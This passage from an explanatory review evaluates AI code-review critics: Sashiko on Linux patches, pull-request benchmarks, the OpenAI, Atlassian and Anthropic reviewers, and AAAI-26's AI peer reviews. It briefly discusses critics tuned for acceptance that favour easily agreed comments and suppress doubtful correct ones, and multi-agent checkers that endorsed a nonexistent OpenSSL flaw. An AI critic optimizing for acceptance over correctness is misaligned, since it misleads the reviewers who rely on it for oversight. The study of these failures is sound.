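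Morton, who decides which memory-management patches go in, had proposed holding back patches until their authors resolved or convincingly refuted everything Sashiko raised. To support this, he counted the replies to his emails mentioning its reviews. In 22 cases the author agreed that the patch needed changes, in 2 the author did not, and 1 was unclear. Another 10 to 15 emails had no reply yet.

Stoakes pointed out that 22 out of 35 is only 63% and, more importantly, that an author who makes a change has accepted at least one comment, not necessarily all of them. Morton's high hit rate and Stoakes's 50% are compatible. In *What's Actually in a Sashiko Review?* (2026), a developer at Microsoft analysed 466 comments from 204 reviews, about 2.3 per review. If each comment independently has a 50% chance of being correct, 75% of reviews with two comments will contain at least one correct comment,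 as will 88% of reviews with three.

The two maintainers also weigh catching bugs against reviewers' time differently. Morton cares so much about keeping bugs out of Linux that he would be happy if "a lot less than 50%" of Sashiko's comments were correct. Stoakes worries about reviewers who are already overworked. Some of Sashiko's comments are so complicated that only an expert can tell whether they are relevant, and a second run may produce new ones. A newcomer might also keep rewriting a patch to satisfy comments that are wrong. But Stoakes uses Sashiko himself, and he credited it with finding a number of real bugs in a series of his own patches. He told Gushchin in March 2026 that about half of its comments on that series had been noise.

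Morton and Stoakes weigh the expected value of a comment differently. Morton gives more weight to the trouble it could save and Stoakes to the work of checking it, so a more accurate count of false alarms wouldn't settle their dispute. In a reply on 23 March 2026, Gushchin suggested a compromise in which authors would have to address only the critical and high-severity concerns. At the end of May, Morton knew of no team that had made Sashiko mandatory.

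Readers of LWN, a news site that covers Linux development, argued about how much harm false alarms do. In *Everyone insane or what?*, pbonzini (2026) reported that most developers he had talked with found the rate of false alarms acceptable. He compared false alarms to the questions a human maintainer asks. pm215 replied that answering a person's question at least teaches that person something, while a tool's false alarm is "pure loss". In *False positive identification rate* (2026), another reader suggested that a convincing false alarm might lead a developer to add a new bug. If that happened often enough, a critic with 53% recall could make the code worse. Sashiko's test would not detect this, because it stops once the critic has commented.

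### Benchmarks made from pull requests

Gushchin tested a system he had helped to build, and OpenAI also tested its own code reviewer on known issues. Other researchers have published benchmarks that compare several critics on pull requests from open-source projects. Some of these benchmarks count a flaw as real if a human reviewer commented on it at the time, and others if somebody later had to fix it.

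*SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026) compares models' code reviews with human reviewers' comments. Kumar collected 350 merged pull requests and tested eight models on 100 of them. When the models saw only the changed lines, a summary and basic details, they raised 21 to 31% of the issues that human reviewers had raised. (The abstract gives the lower figure as 15%, which doesn't match the detailed results.) Across three versions of the prompt, GPT-5.2, acting as judge, marked 19 to 42% of the models' comments as fabricated, meaning factually wrong or about code the model hadn't seen. Kumar's instructions to aim for four to six issues per pull request, whether or not it had that many, may have contributed to this.

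*Code Review Agent Benchmark* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) turns human review comments into tests. For each comment, a model wrote a test that failed on the original code and passed on the corrected version. A coding agent then revised the original code using only a critic's comments, and the critic got credit if the revised code passed. The final set has 234 tests from 184 pull requests. Claude Code passed the most, 32%, and Codex the fewest, 20%. The four critics together passed 41.5%. Human reviewers score 100% only because the researchers discarded any test that the coding agent couldn't pass when given the human comment.

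This method avoids having a model judge whether two comments mean the same thing, but it can be too strict. In one pull request, a human reviewer asked for a text field with no length limit. Claude Code warned about the same limit but suggested raising or documenting it. The test checked for the unlimited field, so Claude Code got no credit. Of the 234 tests, 192 inspect the code instead of running it. Codex passed 38% of the tests that run the code and 16% of those that inspect it.

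The study also shows how incomplete human comments are as a list of flaws. The four critics made 3,528 comments, and their passes add up to 234, about 7 for every 100 comments. Most of what the critics raised was not on the human reviewers' list, and counting all of it as false alarms would put precision at about 7%. But when two annotators read 92 comments on six pull requests, they considered 84% useful. "Useful" is a generous standard that includes suggestions for improvement, and six pull requests are very few, but the gap between 7% and 84% is too wide for these limitations to explain all of it.

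Human comments are much more often incomplete than wrong. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) checked 1,987 substantive comments on files that instruct coding agents and found only 25 confirmed false alarms. Some benchmarks fill the gaps by adding flaws that models found and people confirmed. But a benchmark extended this way still can't measure performance on bugs the models missed, as *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* points out.

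Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *CR-Bench-v2*, started from 500 bugs in open-source Python projects and traced the lines that each fix altered back to the pull request that had last changed them. They kept 174 bugs that came from a single pull request and that a model judged detectable from the code. This method can identify the wrong pull request, because a line may have been correct when it was written and become wrong only when something else changed. In the kernel, by contrast, the developer who fixes a bug names the change that caused it.

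The best critics, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2, found 33.7% and 33.0% of these bugs after criticizing and revising their own reviews. They found 49% and 46% of the high-severity bugs. The researchers also measured what share of comments were useful, whether or not they concerned the known bug. Gemini Code Assist, a commercial product, did well on this measure, with 78.0%, but found only 8.1% of the known bugs. A company could therefore truthfully advertise that most of its critic's comments are useful, even if the critic misses most known bugs.

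These percentages depend on judgements that even experts find difficult. Three models scored the comments, and they agreed more on the critics' ranking than on how good each one was. When three experienced developers labelled 60 of the comments, agreement between pairs ranged from 48 to 75%. The results also differ between papers on the same benchmark. The earlier *CR-Bench* (2026) found that making a critic revise its review produced more noise, but in the newer paper revision improved both recall and usefulness.

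Yang and colleagues tested eight recent models on 265 changes that had introduced security vulnerabilities into nine large systems, including the Firefox browser and OpenSSL, an encryption library. Recall ranged from 32.5% to 78.1% and was highest for Grok 4.6 and GPT-6 Sol.

| Test | Material | What counts as a real flaw | Best recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar | 100 pull requests | A human reviewer raised it | 31% |
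| Zhang and colleagues | 184 pull requests | A human reviewer raised it and a test could capture it | 32% |
| Pereira and colleagues | 174 pull requests | Somebody later fixed it | 34% |
| Gushchin | 1,000 kernel bugs | Somebody later fixed it | 53% |
| Yang and colleagues | 265 changes | It was a security vulnerability | 78% |

The last column is not a reliable ranking of critics. Human reviewers often comment on design or on a project's conventions, and a critic that ignores these may still be good at finding bugs. This helps explain the low scores in the first two rows but not the difference between the next two. Pereira and colleagues removed bugs that looked undetectable and Gushchin didn't, so Sashiko should have had the harder test. Its higher score may come from a newer model, a longer procedure, instructions written for the kernel, or more lenient scoring. We can't tell which, because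 nobody has run Sashiko and the other critics on the same bugs.

The software around a model also affects how many defects it finds. Yang and colleagues found that OpenAI's Codex Security lowered recall by 8.3 percentage points, mostly because it abstained, while Anthropic's Defending Code raised it by 7.7 points at a higher cost. All eight models Kumar tested did worse when the prompt included more of the surrounding code, although the prompts were short and the models couldn't look anything up.

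Most of these tests also cover only one round of review, but real reviews often take several as the author revises the code. *From Static to Dynamic* (2026) covers 2,269 multi-round review tasks, and models did worse as the number of rounds increased.

### Bugs nobody had found

Sashiko reads the code around a patch as well as the patch itself, so it sometimes reports old bugs that the patch's author had nothing to do with. About 9% of the 466 comments analyzed concerned such bugs. These comments were concentrated in 19% of the reviews, where they made up 28% of the text on average.

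These comments can be a nuisance for the person who submitted the patch. In June 2026, Sashiko made two complaints about the code around a small patch by a developer named Wei Yang. One concerned a problem that already had a fix under way. Yang wasn't sure whether the other was a bug and had to ask a colleague. Stoakes complained in the thread that comments like these had taken up a lot of time and held up other patches. The complaint Yang was unsure about also illustrates the problem with the second condition, that comments should be easy to check, because he needed help even though he was working on that code.

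The same behavior has turned up real bugs. In May 2026, Kiryl Shutsemau, a developer at Meta, posted fixes for six bugs that Sashiko had reported while reviewing his new feature. All six were already in the kernel and unrelated to the feature (mailing-list thread, 2026). This was a small, unplanned prospective test, because a developer who knew the code agreed with Sashiko's reports and wrote fixes for the bugs.

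Other projects have received more AI reports than they could sort. curl, a widely used tool for transferring data over the internet, ran a bug bounty, which paid outsiders for reporting genuine security flaws. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) reports that AI-generated submissions drove the share of reports that the project confirmed below 5%, and that it closed the programme permanently. In March 2026, HackerOne, a company that runs such programmes, paused its Internet Bug Bounty because AI had increased submissions beyond what it could sort.

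The difference between 5% at curl and roughly 50% for Sashiko probably has a lot to do with who sends the reports. Someone who uses AI to write a bounty report puts little effort into it and gets paid if it is right, while the project's maintainers lose time checking it if it is wrong. Sashiko's developers need the goodwill of the people who read its reviews, and they built in several stages to remove weak complaints. The curl figure also covers everything people submitted, so it reflects how people used AI more than how well the best critics perform.

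Having more models check bug reports may not be enough to filter out the bad ones. *Refute-or-Promote* describes a system in which some AI agents report security flaws and others try to refute the reports. In one case, more than 80 agents, including those assigned to attack the claim, unanimously endorsed a flaw in OpenSSL that did not exist. The paper says that a single practical test, rather than better arguments, exposed the system's most instructive failure.

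If a maintainer confirms a previously unknown bug, that is strong evidence that critics find natural flaws, which is the first condition. Nobody planted the bug, and the critic can't have memorized the fix, because no fix existed. The person who confirms it is also usually responsible for the code. Rejections are harder to interpret. Gushchin cites syzkaller, an automatic testing tool for the kernel, which usually has hundreds of open bug reports that are all real but not always urgent. A report may therefore be correct even if nobody acts on it.

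The number of confirmed bugs is weak evidence about recall, because nobody knows how many bugs the critic missed. Finding six old kernel bugs would give Sashiko a recall of 60% if the code it read contained ten bugs, but only 1% if it contained 600. A long list of confirmed bugs may mean that the critic is good, or just that the code contained many bugs.

Two separate searches of the same code would allow a rough estimate of how many bugs it contains. Suppose one critic finds 40 real bugs and another finds 50, with 20 in common. The first critic has found 40% of the second one's bugs. If its recall across all the bugs is also 40%, the total is about 100 (40 ÷ 0.4). But bugs that are easy for one critic are likely to be easy for the other, especially if both use similar models, so the real total is probably higher and the recall lower.

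## Critics in daily use on pull requests

Several companies now run AI critics on every change their engineers propose. The person responsible for the code decides what to do about each comment, and the review system records the decision, which provides evidence that benchmarks lack. These records are easy to misread, because published figures for the share of comments developers act on range from under 1% to over 70%, and much of that range comes from studies counting different things.

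### OpenAI's deployed reviewer

CriticGPT worked from one snippet of code at a time. The reviewer that Trębacz and colleagues described in December 2025 can open any file in the repository and run code. OpenAI trained it specifically to review code with few false alarms.

A critic should have higher recall and precision when it can see the whole repository and run code. Suppose a change makes a function return nothing when it can't find a user, instead of raising an error. The changed lines look fine, but code in another file reads the user's name without checking that there is a user, and will now crash. A critic that sees only the changed lines can only guess whether other code depends on the old behaviour. With the whole repository, it can find every call to the function, and if it can run code, it can trigger the crash before it comments. Trębacz and colleagues report that GPT-5 caught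 more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms once it had access to the repository and could run code, and that dedicated training improved it further.

They also had people rate several models' comments on recent commits from popular open-source projects. GPT-5, given a default prompt and only the changed lines, made many high-impact comments but also raised many false alarms. GPT-5-Codex, the version trained for review, made comments that were less likely to be wrong or unimportant. These commits were closer to everyday work than the programs in CriticGPT's tests, which were all faulty. But the post doesn't state how many commits the raters covered or how well they knew the projects, and someone unfamiliar with a code base can easily misjudge whether a comment is right.

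Even with better tools, the developers had to choose between catching more bugs and raising fewer false alarms. They accepted "modestly reduced recall" to get comments that engineers would trust, because people bypass a tool that is slow or noisy. A team can shift the balance with written instructions, which can ask for anything from only the most certain and critical problems to as many findings as possible.

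Holding back doubtful comments is sensible for a product, but it makes the critic less useful for oversight. Some of those comments will be correct, and they may concern the flaws that are hardest to confirm, where people most need help. The deployment figures don't show this loss because they describe only the comments that the critic made.

OpenAI published three such figures:

- Authors changed the code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments.
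- More than 80% of the reactions to its comments were positive.
- In October 2025 it handled more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside the company.

The developer reported these figures for its own product, and the post gives no comparable figures for human reviewers. The third figure measures use, not quality. The second covers only people who reacted, and they may be a small minority. Atlassian put similar buttons on its own reviewer's comments and found that engineers rarely clicked them. The first figure is the most informative, but authors often made the changes with help from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. When an agent will make the edit, accepting a doubtful comment takes less effort than checking whether it is right.

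### Atlassian's reviewer and its filter

Atlassian makes software for development teams, including the code-hosting service Bitbucket. Tantithamthavorn, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *RovoDev Code Reviewer*, describe a critic that the company ran for a year on more than 1,900 of its own repositories, where it left over 54,000 comments, about two per pull request. It works in three steps:

1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reads the change, its description and the related entry in the company's task tracker, and writes candidate comments.
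2. A smaller model, GPT-4o mini, discards comments that don't fit the change.
3. A third model predicts which of the remaining comments will lead the author to edit the code. Only those reach the author.

In one week of July 2025, engineers resolved 38.7% of the critic's comments and 44.5% of those by human reviewers. A comment counted as resolved if the author changed the lines it referred to in the next commit. The critic, a model from 2024, came within six points of the human reviewers partly because its comments were filtered. Atlassian had trained the filter on more than 50,000 earlier comments, each labelled by whether the code changed afterwards, so it selects for the same outcome that the company reports as a sign of quality. The human comments were not filtered in this way.

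Atlassian calls this label its "ground truth" for a good comment. A filter trained on it will tend to keep minor complaints that engineers usually fix and drop correct warnings that they usually put off. This may already affect comments about design. According to Atlassian's *What is Rovo Dev Code Reviews?*, engineers resolved 36 to 43% of comments about readability, bugs and maintainability, but were less likely to resolve design comments straight away because these often call for broader changes or more discussion.

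The company also reports faster reviews. The median pull request with comments from the critic took 14.35 hours from creation to merging, 31% less than the 20.73 hours for those without. The two groups may have differed in other ways, since nobody assigned the comments at random. To address this, Tantithamthavorn and colleagues compared the 52 weeks before the wide release with the 24 weeks after it and again found a significant drop in the time to merge, though any other change around that time could have contributed.

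People also wrote fewer comments, 2.87 per pull request where the critic had commented and 4.45 where it hadn't. Atlassian counts this as saved work, which it may be if the critic had already raised what people would have written. But in Atlassian's own test on past pull requests, the critic made at least one comment that matched a human reviewer's in place and meaning on only 7% of them. Reviewers may equally have written fewer comments because they looked less closely after the critic had commented, and the company's data can't distinguish the two explanations. *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (2026) cites a separate analysis of 1.02 million pull requests in which AI agents' involvement was associated with faster decisions under some patterns of adoption, but not with better reviews.

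### Anthropic's count of incorrect findings

Anthropic released a code reviewer in early 2026 that runs several AI agents in parallel to look for bugs. The agents check one another's findings, and the tool ranks the remaining ones by severity. It is designed for depth rather than speed, and VentureBeat reported that a review took about 20 minutes and cost $15 to $25. In one case the reviewer flagged a one-line change, of the sort people tend to approve at a glance, that would have broken login on a live service.

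Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that the company's engineers marked less than 1% of the tool's findings as incorrect. A spokesperson told VentureBeat that "marked incorrect" meant an engineer had closed the comment without fixing the problem. The count therefore leaves out false alarms that engineers ignored without closing the comment, so the figure does not establish a precision of over 99%, which would be far better than anything else covered here. The count can also include correct comments that engineers closed because the problem could wait, but ignored comments are probably much more common. VentureBeat noted that Anthropic had not published a controlled comparison with the judgement of expert reviewers.

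The rest of Anthropic's figures measure how much the reviewer comments, not whether its comments are correct. It reported issues in 84% of changes of more than 1,000 lines, with an average of 7.5 issues, and in 31% of changes under 50 lines. The share of the company's pull requests that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%.

### Suggestions in 300 open-source projects

Independent researchers can't see inside these companies, but they can read public discussions on GitHub, the largest host of open-source code. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison of AI and human reviewers covered here, with 278,790 review conversations from 300 projects. Developers adopted 16.6% of the code suggestions from AI reviewers and 56.5% of those from people.

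A code suggestion here is a replacement for specific lines that the pull request's author can accept with a click. The researchers counted a suggestion as adopted if the author changed those lines to something closer to the suggestion than to the original, and the change was still there when the pull request was merged. An author who agreed that there was a bug but fixed it differently could be counted as not adopting the suggestion.

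Even for suggestions about defects alone, developers adopted 16.7% of the AI's and 53.7% of people's, so the gap is not simply due to AI reviewers raising different subjects. The gap is smaller under a looser measure that also covers comments in plain words and accepts any fix that addresses them. By this measure, 24.5% of conversations led to a related change before any human replied when an AI reviewed code written by people, compared with 47.6% when people reviewed people's code without an AI taking part.

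Adoption rates also hide how much more the AI reviewers wrote. They made 88,011 suggestions and people made 25,673, so developers adopted about 14,600 from AI reviewers and 14,500 from people. By this count the two contributed almost equally to the code. The difference was in what authors had to read to get there, with about 73,400 unused suggestions from AI reviewers and 11,200 from people. (People also gave most of their feedback without ready-made code, so this leaves out much of what they contributed.)

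Zhong and colleagues found that adopted AI suggestions added an average of 0.24 lines of code, compared with 0.09 for adopted human suggestions. The AI suggestions also slightly increased cyclomatic complexity, a count of the separate paths through a program, while the human suggestions slightly reduced it. The researchers advise reviewing adopted AI suggestions carefully to keep the code easy to maintain.

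That advice is reasonable, but the measurements don't show that AI suggestions made the code worse. The effect is tiny, about one extra line for every four suggestions, and only nine of the 111 metrics differed significantly. Many good fixes make a program longer and more complex. If a critic points out that a list may be empty and the author adds a check, the program gains a line and an execution path. AI reviewers devoted more of their suggestions to defects than human reviewers did, so we would expect some of this difference even if every suggestion was right.

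### Pull requests that only bots reviewed

Another study, *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026), draws a stronger conclusion from weaker data. It compared merge rates for pull requests according to who had commented on them. Projects merged 45.2% of those with comments only from bots and 68.4% of those with comments only from people. The paper concludes that bots can't effectively replace human reviewers and that noisy comments contribute substantially to authors abandoning their pull requests.

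The difference in merge rates is too large to be chance, although the bot-only group had only 281 pull requests. Part of the difference comes from counting open pull requests as not merged. Among pull requests with a final decision, projects merged 56% in the bot-only group and 76% in the human-only group. AI coding agents wrote all the pull requests in the collection, so the result may not apply to code that people write.

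It is much less clear that the bots caused the difference. Maintainers tend to spend time on changes they hope to merge, so human comments may reflect interest as much as they help, and a pull request without them may be one that nobody wanted. A low merge rate also isn't necessarily bad. If a bot finds a serious security hole in an AI-written change and the maintainers close the pull request, the bot has worked as intended, but this study counts the result as a failure.

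To test whether noise was to blame, the researchers examined the 98 bot-only pull requests that projects had closed without merging. They counted a comment as "signal" if it contained certain keywords, such as ones related to crashes, security, performance or design, and checked the matches by hand. In 60% of these pull requests, at most 30% of the comments counted as signal. The paper acknowledges that this method can miss important comments. For example, "this adds the tax twice" describes a serious bug but might contain none of the keywords.

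More importantly, the researchers didn't calculate the same ratio for merged pull requests, so we can't tell whether noisy comments were more common on the abandoned ones. GitHub's security scanner, which reviewed 36 of the 98, is also not a general-purpose critic of the kind discussed here. The paper recommends specialized bots partly because one scored 100%, but that bot reviewed only one pull request in the sample.

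### Where the range of 0.9 to 19.2% comes from

Chowdhury and colleagues also cite a finding that developers address only 0.9 to 19.2% of bots' comments, compared with 60% of people's. These figures come from Sun, Kuang and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?*, who studied small add-ons that send a project's changes to a language model and post its reply. The range is not a margin of error. It runs from the worst to the best of four tools:

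| Tool | Where it comments | Comments addressed |
|---|---|---|
| code-review-gpt | Whole files | 0.9% |
| ChatGPT-CodeReview | Whole files | 4.2% |
| ai-codereviewer | Specific blocks of code | 6.5% |
| CodeRabbit's ai-pr-reviewer | Specific blocks of code | 19.2% |

The tools with the lowest rates comment on whole files, so the author has to work out which lines each comment is about. They also make many comments that nobody could act on. About 40% of ChatGPT-CodeReview's comments contained no specific suggestion, only something like a summary of the code or advice to test it thoroughly, but they were still counted in the total. Excluding such comments would raise its rate to about 7%, CodeRabbit's to 25% and the human rate to 75%, so they explain only a little of the gap.

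Sun and colleagues used one language model to pick out the comments with a usable suggestion and another to judge whether later changes had carried it out. The models' final verdicts were right about 92% of the time on 150 comments that people had also labelled, so the measurement is fairly sound. But the review tools were simple. The researchers selected them in January 2025, and most relied on OpenAI models from then or earlier. The range is therefore a poor guide to what a current critic with access to the whole repository would achieve.

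### Why the rates disagree

At the other extreme, Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) collected 54,713 comments by three newer AI reviewers, Copilot, Cursor and Codex, in 341 Python projects for *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*. Developers left 15,652 of the comments unresolved and resolved the other 71%. A comment counted as resolved if someone marked its discussion as resolved on GitHub, which people can do without changing any code.

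If an engineer closes a comment without fixing anything, the comment is a success by the first definition, but Anthropic would count it as an incorrect finding.

| Study | What counts as acting on a comment | Which comments | AI | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | A later change carried out at least one suggestion | All in the sample, including those with no suggestion | 0.9–19.2% | 60.0% |
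| Zhong and colleagues | The merged code moved towards the suggested code | Only those with ready-made code | 16.6% | 56.5% |
| Tantithamthavorn and colleagues | The author changed the lines in the next commit | Those that passed the filter, in one week | 38.7% | 44.5% |
| Trębacz and colleagues | The author addressed it with a code change | Those by OpenAI's reviewer | 52.7% | Not given |
| Cynthia and colleagues | Someone marked the discussion as resolved | Those by three AI reviewers | 71% | Not given |

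A critic's success rate depends on how success is defined, as an invented example shows. Suppose a critic leaves 100 comments, of which 85 make a specific suggestion and 50 include ready-made code. Developers fix 30 of the problems, 12 with the critic's code and 18 in their own way, and mark those discussions as resolved. They mark another 10 comments as incorrect and resolve them without changing anything, and they ignore the remaining 60. The success rate is 24% if we count adopted code (12 of 50), 30% if we count all fixes (30 of 100), 35% if we leave out comments with no specific suggestion (30 of 85), 40% if we count resolved discussions (40 of 100), and 90% if we count every comment not marked as incorrect (90 of 100).

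The measures differ most in how they treat comments that get no response. Only about 7% of the unresolved comments that Cynthia and colleagues collected had received any reply. Most measures count an ignored comment as a failure, Anthropic's counts it as acceptable, and some studies leave it out. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (2026), for instance, examines comments by the commercial reviewer CodeRabbit that developers gave feedback on. Developers rejected 56.3% of 31,073 such comments, according to *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory*. That figure covers only comments that received feedback, and developers may be more likely to respond to a comment that annoys them.

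The number of comments matters too. Atlassian's filtered critic left about 2 comments per pull request, while ChatGPT-CodeReview left almost 9. An author who gets nine comments may start to skip them. But volume can't be the whole explanation, because CodeRabbit's tool left about 11 per pull request and still had the highest rate of the four tools that Sun and colleagues compared.

The developers whose code is reviewed also differ. Atlassian's figures come from its own engineers, and OpenAI's acceptance rate seems to come from OpenAI's. These engineers are colleagues of the people who built the tool, so they may have more patience with it, and it may suit their code better than other people's. In open-source projects, a pull request may come from a volunteer who never asked for an AI review. Sun and colleagues found that developers were more likely to act on comments when somebody had deliberately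 requested the review.

### What acceptance can tell us about correctness

Companies often treat acceptance as though it were precision. OpenHands' *The Verification Stack* (2026), by a developer of coding agents, does so by definition, since it uses "precision" for the share of its review bot's suggestions that authors incorporate. Three invented comments on a program that takes payments show what can go wrong:

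- The critic warns that two simultaneous requests could charge a customer twice. The author agrees, but a fix would require changes to the database, so she records the problem for next month and merges her change.
- The critic suggests renaming a variable from `tmp` to `total`. The author accepts with one click.
- The critic warns that a number could be zero and crash a division. It can't, because an earlier step rules this out, but the author adds a check anyway because it takes ten seconds.

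The acceptance rate is two out of three, but the author accepted one trivial comment and one false one and left the only serious bug in the program. An Atlassian engineer described something close to the third case when commenting on a suggestion from Rovo Dev: "Good suggestion. Incorrect. But highlighted something worth commenting in the code itself."

The first case appears to be common. Zhong and colleagues read the discussions of 383 AI suggestions that developers had answered but not adopted. The suggestion was incorrect in 28.7% of cases and unnecessary in 16.4%. In 24.0% the developer fixed the problem another way, in 11.2% the developer claimed to have fixed it but the researchers found no matching change, and in about 8.5% the developer put it off. So in about 44% of these cases, the developer seems to have accepted that the critic had found a problem. Developers also leave 40 to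 56% of human reviewers' comments unaddressed in these studies, and few would conclude from this that human reviewers are wrong half the time.

To infer precision from acceptance, we would need to know how authors treat both kinds of comment. If p is the critic's precision, u the share of correct comments that authors act on and v the share of false ones, then

acceptance rate = p × u + (1 − p) × v, so p = (acceptance rate − v) / (u − v).

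OpenAI's engineers acted on 52.7% of the reviewer's comments, but the share that were correct could be much higher or lower. If engineers act on 60% of correct comments and 5% of false ones, the reviewer's precision is 87%. If they act on 90% of correct comments and 20% of false ones, it is 47%. Both sets of assumptions are plausible. A company could estimate precision directly with fairly little work by having engineers who know the code check a random sample of comments, including ignored ones.

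Acceptance is more useful for comparing versions of a critic within one team, where u and v may stay roughly constant. Even then, a critic's acceptance rate can rise because its comments become easier to agree with. Cynthia and colleagues found that ready-made code was the strongest predictor of whether developers resolved a comment, and that developers were less likely to act on long or complex comments. Optimizing a critic for acceptance would therefore favour short comments with a quick fix, even though subtle bugs often need long explanations.

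### How many false alarms developers tolerate

Programmers dealt with false alarms long before language models. Static analysis tools use fixed rules to search code for bugs without running it. The developers of Coverity, a well-known commercial tool of this kind, found that users tended to start ignoring it once false alarms made up more than roughly 30% of its reports, or in other words, once its precision fell below about 70%.

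This ceiling describes when people lose patience, which can happen while a tool is still well worth using. In the earlier invented example about the value of a comment, a critic broke even at a precision of only 23%. If users give up when precision falls below 70%, a team would ignore a critic with precision between 23% and 70% even though it would save them time on balance. That supports OpenAI's decision to put precision first.

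Acceptance rates don't directly show which current critics stay under the ceiling, but we can make a rough estimate from the reasons Zhong and colleagues collected. Developers did not adopt 83.4% of AI suggestions, and 28.7% of the unadopted suggestions in the sample were incorrect. If that share holds for all unadopted suggestions, about 24% of the AI reviewers' suggestions were false alarms. Adding the unnecessary ones raises the share to 38%. The ceiling lies between the two figures. For both, we assume that the suggestions developers ignored were like those they answered, and that all the adopted ones were right. We also count bad replacement code as a false alarm even when the problem behind it was real.

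CodeRabbit's 56.3% rejection rate is well above 30%, but it includes comments that were redundant, out of scope or at odds with the developer's intent, as well as false ones. Estimates of the share of false comments from Sashiko, the Linux kernel's reviewer, range from under 20% in its documentation to about half among developers who receive its comments. OpenAI's reviewer may well be under the 30% ceiling. If OpenAI's engineers act on one in ten of its false comments and fewer than 71% of its correct ones, more than 70% of its comments are correct, and developers in these studies acted on only 44 to 60% of comments from people.

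The rate of false alarms that developers tolerate from rule-based tools may not apply exactly to AI critics. A rule-based tool tends to repeat the same kind of mistake, so programmers can learn to recognize its false alarms quickly. A language model's false alarms are more varied and come with a fluent argument, which may take longer to refute. But a critic can supply an input that triggers the failure, and developers may tolerate more false alarms from a critic that shows how to check its claims.

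## Critics of scientific papers and reviews

A programmer can often check a critic's comment by running the code, but comments on scientific papers can rarely be checked this way. If a critic objects that an experiment lacks a fair comparison, or that a conclusion goes further than the data, someone who knows the field has to read the passage and decide, and a second expert may disagree. Papers are therefore a harder test of whether critics' gains on code carry over to other work. They are also realistic in most of the ways that matter, because researchers write them for their own purposes, make most of the errors themselves, and may gain or lose jobs depending on how the papers are judged.

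AI conferences were quick to try critics because they are short of reviewers. AAAI, one of the largest, received more than 30,000 submissions for its 2026 meeting, about twice as many as the year before, and needed over 28,000 people to review them.

### An AI review for every paper at AAAI-26

*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes a conference that gave one clearly labelled AI review to each of the 22,977 papers that entered full review in late 2025. Each paper also had at least two human reviews. The AI review contained no score or recommendation and replaced no human reviewer. Senior committee members could use it in deciding which papers to advance to a second round, and authors whose papers advanced could reply to it.

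The system used GPT-5 and worked in stages:

1. Another model converted the paper into text, because GPT-5 misread some equations and tables in the original file.
2. GPT-5 examined the paper five times, looking in turn at its story (the problem and the main claim), presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. It could run Python code to check evaluations and correctness, and search the web to judge significance.
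3. It combined the findings into a draft review.
4. It compared the draft with the paper, looked for unsupported claims and revised the review.

The whole batch took less than a day and cost under $1 per paper. The reviews contained almost no invented references, a common failing of language models. In 100 sampled reviews with 1,356 citations, the researchers found one real mistake, a paper attributed to the wrong venue. A second model then checked the reviews for offensive language, signs of bias and disclosures of authors' names, and people inspected whatever it flagged. But this model wasn't given the papers, so it couldn't check whether the criticisms were right.

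### Preferred reviews and correct reviews

Authors and committee members could rate any human or AI review they saw by agreeing or disagreeing with statements on a scale from −2 to 2. The organizers received 5,834 responses.

| Statement about the review | AI reviews compared with human ones |
|---|---|
| Accurately identified technical errors | 0.67 better |
| Raised points I had not considered | 0.61 better |
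| Gave useful suggestions on presentation | 0.54 better |
| Gave useful suggestions on research design | 0.49 better |
| Was thorough | 0.48 better |
| Overemphasized minor issues | 0.38 worse |
| Made technical errors of its own | 0.22 worse |
| Made wrong or unhelpful suggestions | 0.11 worse |

Overall, 53.9% of respondents considered the AI reviews useful and 20.2% did not. Committee members tended to agree that the AI review had found problems a human would have struggled to catch (46.6%), but also that it had missed points a human would probably have caught (49.4%). In written comments, the most frequent complaint was that the AI judged novelty and importance poorly. Respondents also complained that it focused on minor points, wrote too much and misread the paper.

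Respondents said that AI reviews were better than human ones at finding technical errors but also contained more technical errors of their own. Both can be true if the AI makes more technical claims than people do. Experts would have had to check a sample of the AI's claims against the papers to find out what share were right, and the study reports no such check. Authors may well prefer a long, specific and courteous review to a few curt sentences, even if only the curt review identifies a fatal flaw.

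The sizes of these differences are also uncertain because of who answered. Authors returned only 575 questionnaires about AI reviews, so at most one paper in 40 is represented. Authors also supplied 65% of the ratings of human reviews but only 29% of the ratings of AI reviews. If authors rated every review, human or AI, one point lower than committee members did, AI reviews would come out 0.37 points ahead in the pooled figures even if nobody preferred them. The mix of respondents could therefore account for a good part of some of the pooled gaps, but it can't explain the whole result, because Biswas and colleagues also analysed the groups separately and found a stronger preference for AI reviews among authors.

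Only 13.8% of committee members reported that the AI review had changed their view of the paper. Every paper received an AI review, so there is no comparison group for testing whether the reviews changed any decisions.

### Weaknesses planted in accepted papers

To measure detection directly, the same researchers had GPT-5.4 edit the source files of 120 papers from the previous year's conference, producing 783 versions with one planted flaw each, such as a missing comparison with a rival method or a misinterpreted result. They compared reviews from the full AAAI-26 system with reviews produced by a single request to review the paper. A model judged whether each review had named the planted flaw. Human checkers examined 40 of these judgements and unanimously agreed with 39.

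| Kind of flaw | Found with a single prompt | Found by the full system |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 61% | 76% |
| Evaluations | 52% | 75% |
| Story | 35% | 67% |
| Presentation | 42% | 57% |
| Significance | 26% | 45% |
| All | 43% | 64% |

Some of the missed flaws may not have deserved a comment. Two people inspected 35 of them, and both thought a reviewer should raise 22. For presentation and significance, they agreed on only three of the seven flaws in each category. The low scores in those rows may therefore partly reflect poor test material.

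The stage devoted to significance named 53% of the significance flaws, but the finished review named only 45%, so the system left out some flaws it had already described. Like CriticGPT's test sets, the benchmark contains only flawed work, so it can't show how many false alarms came with the improvement.

### A randomized trial at ICLR 2025

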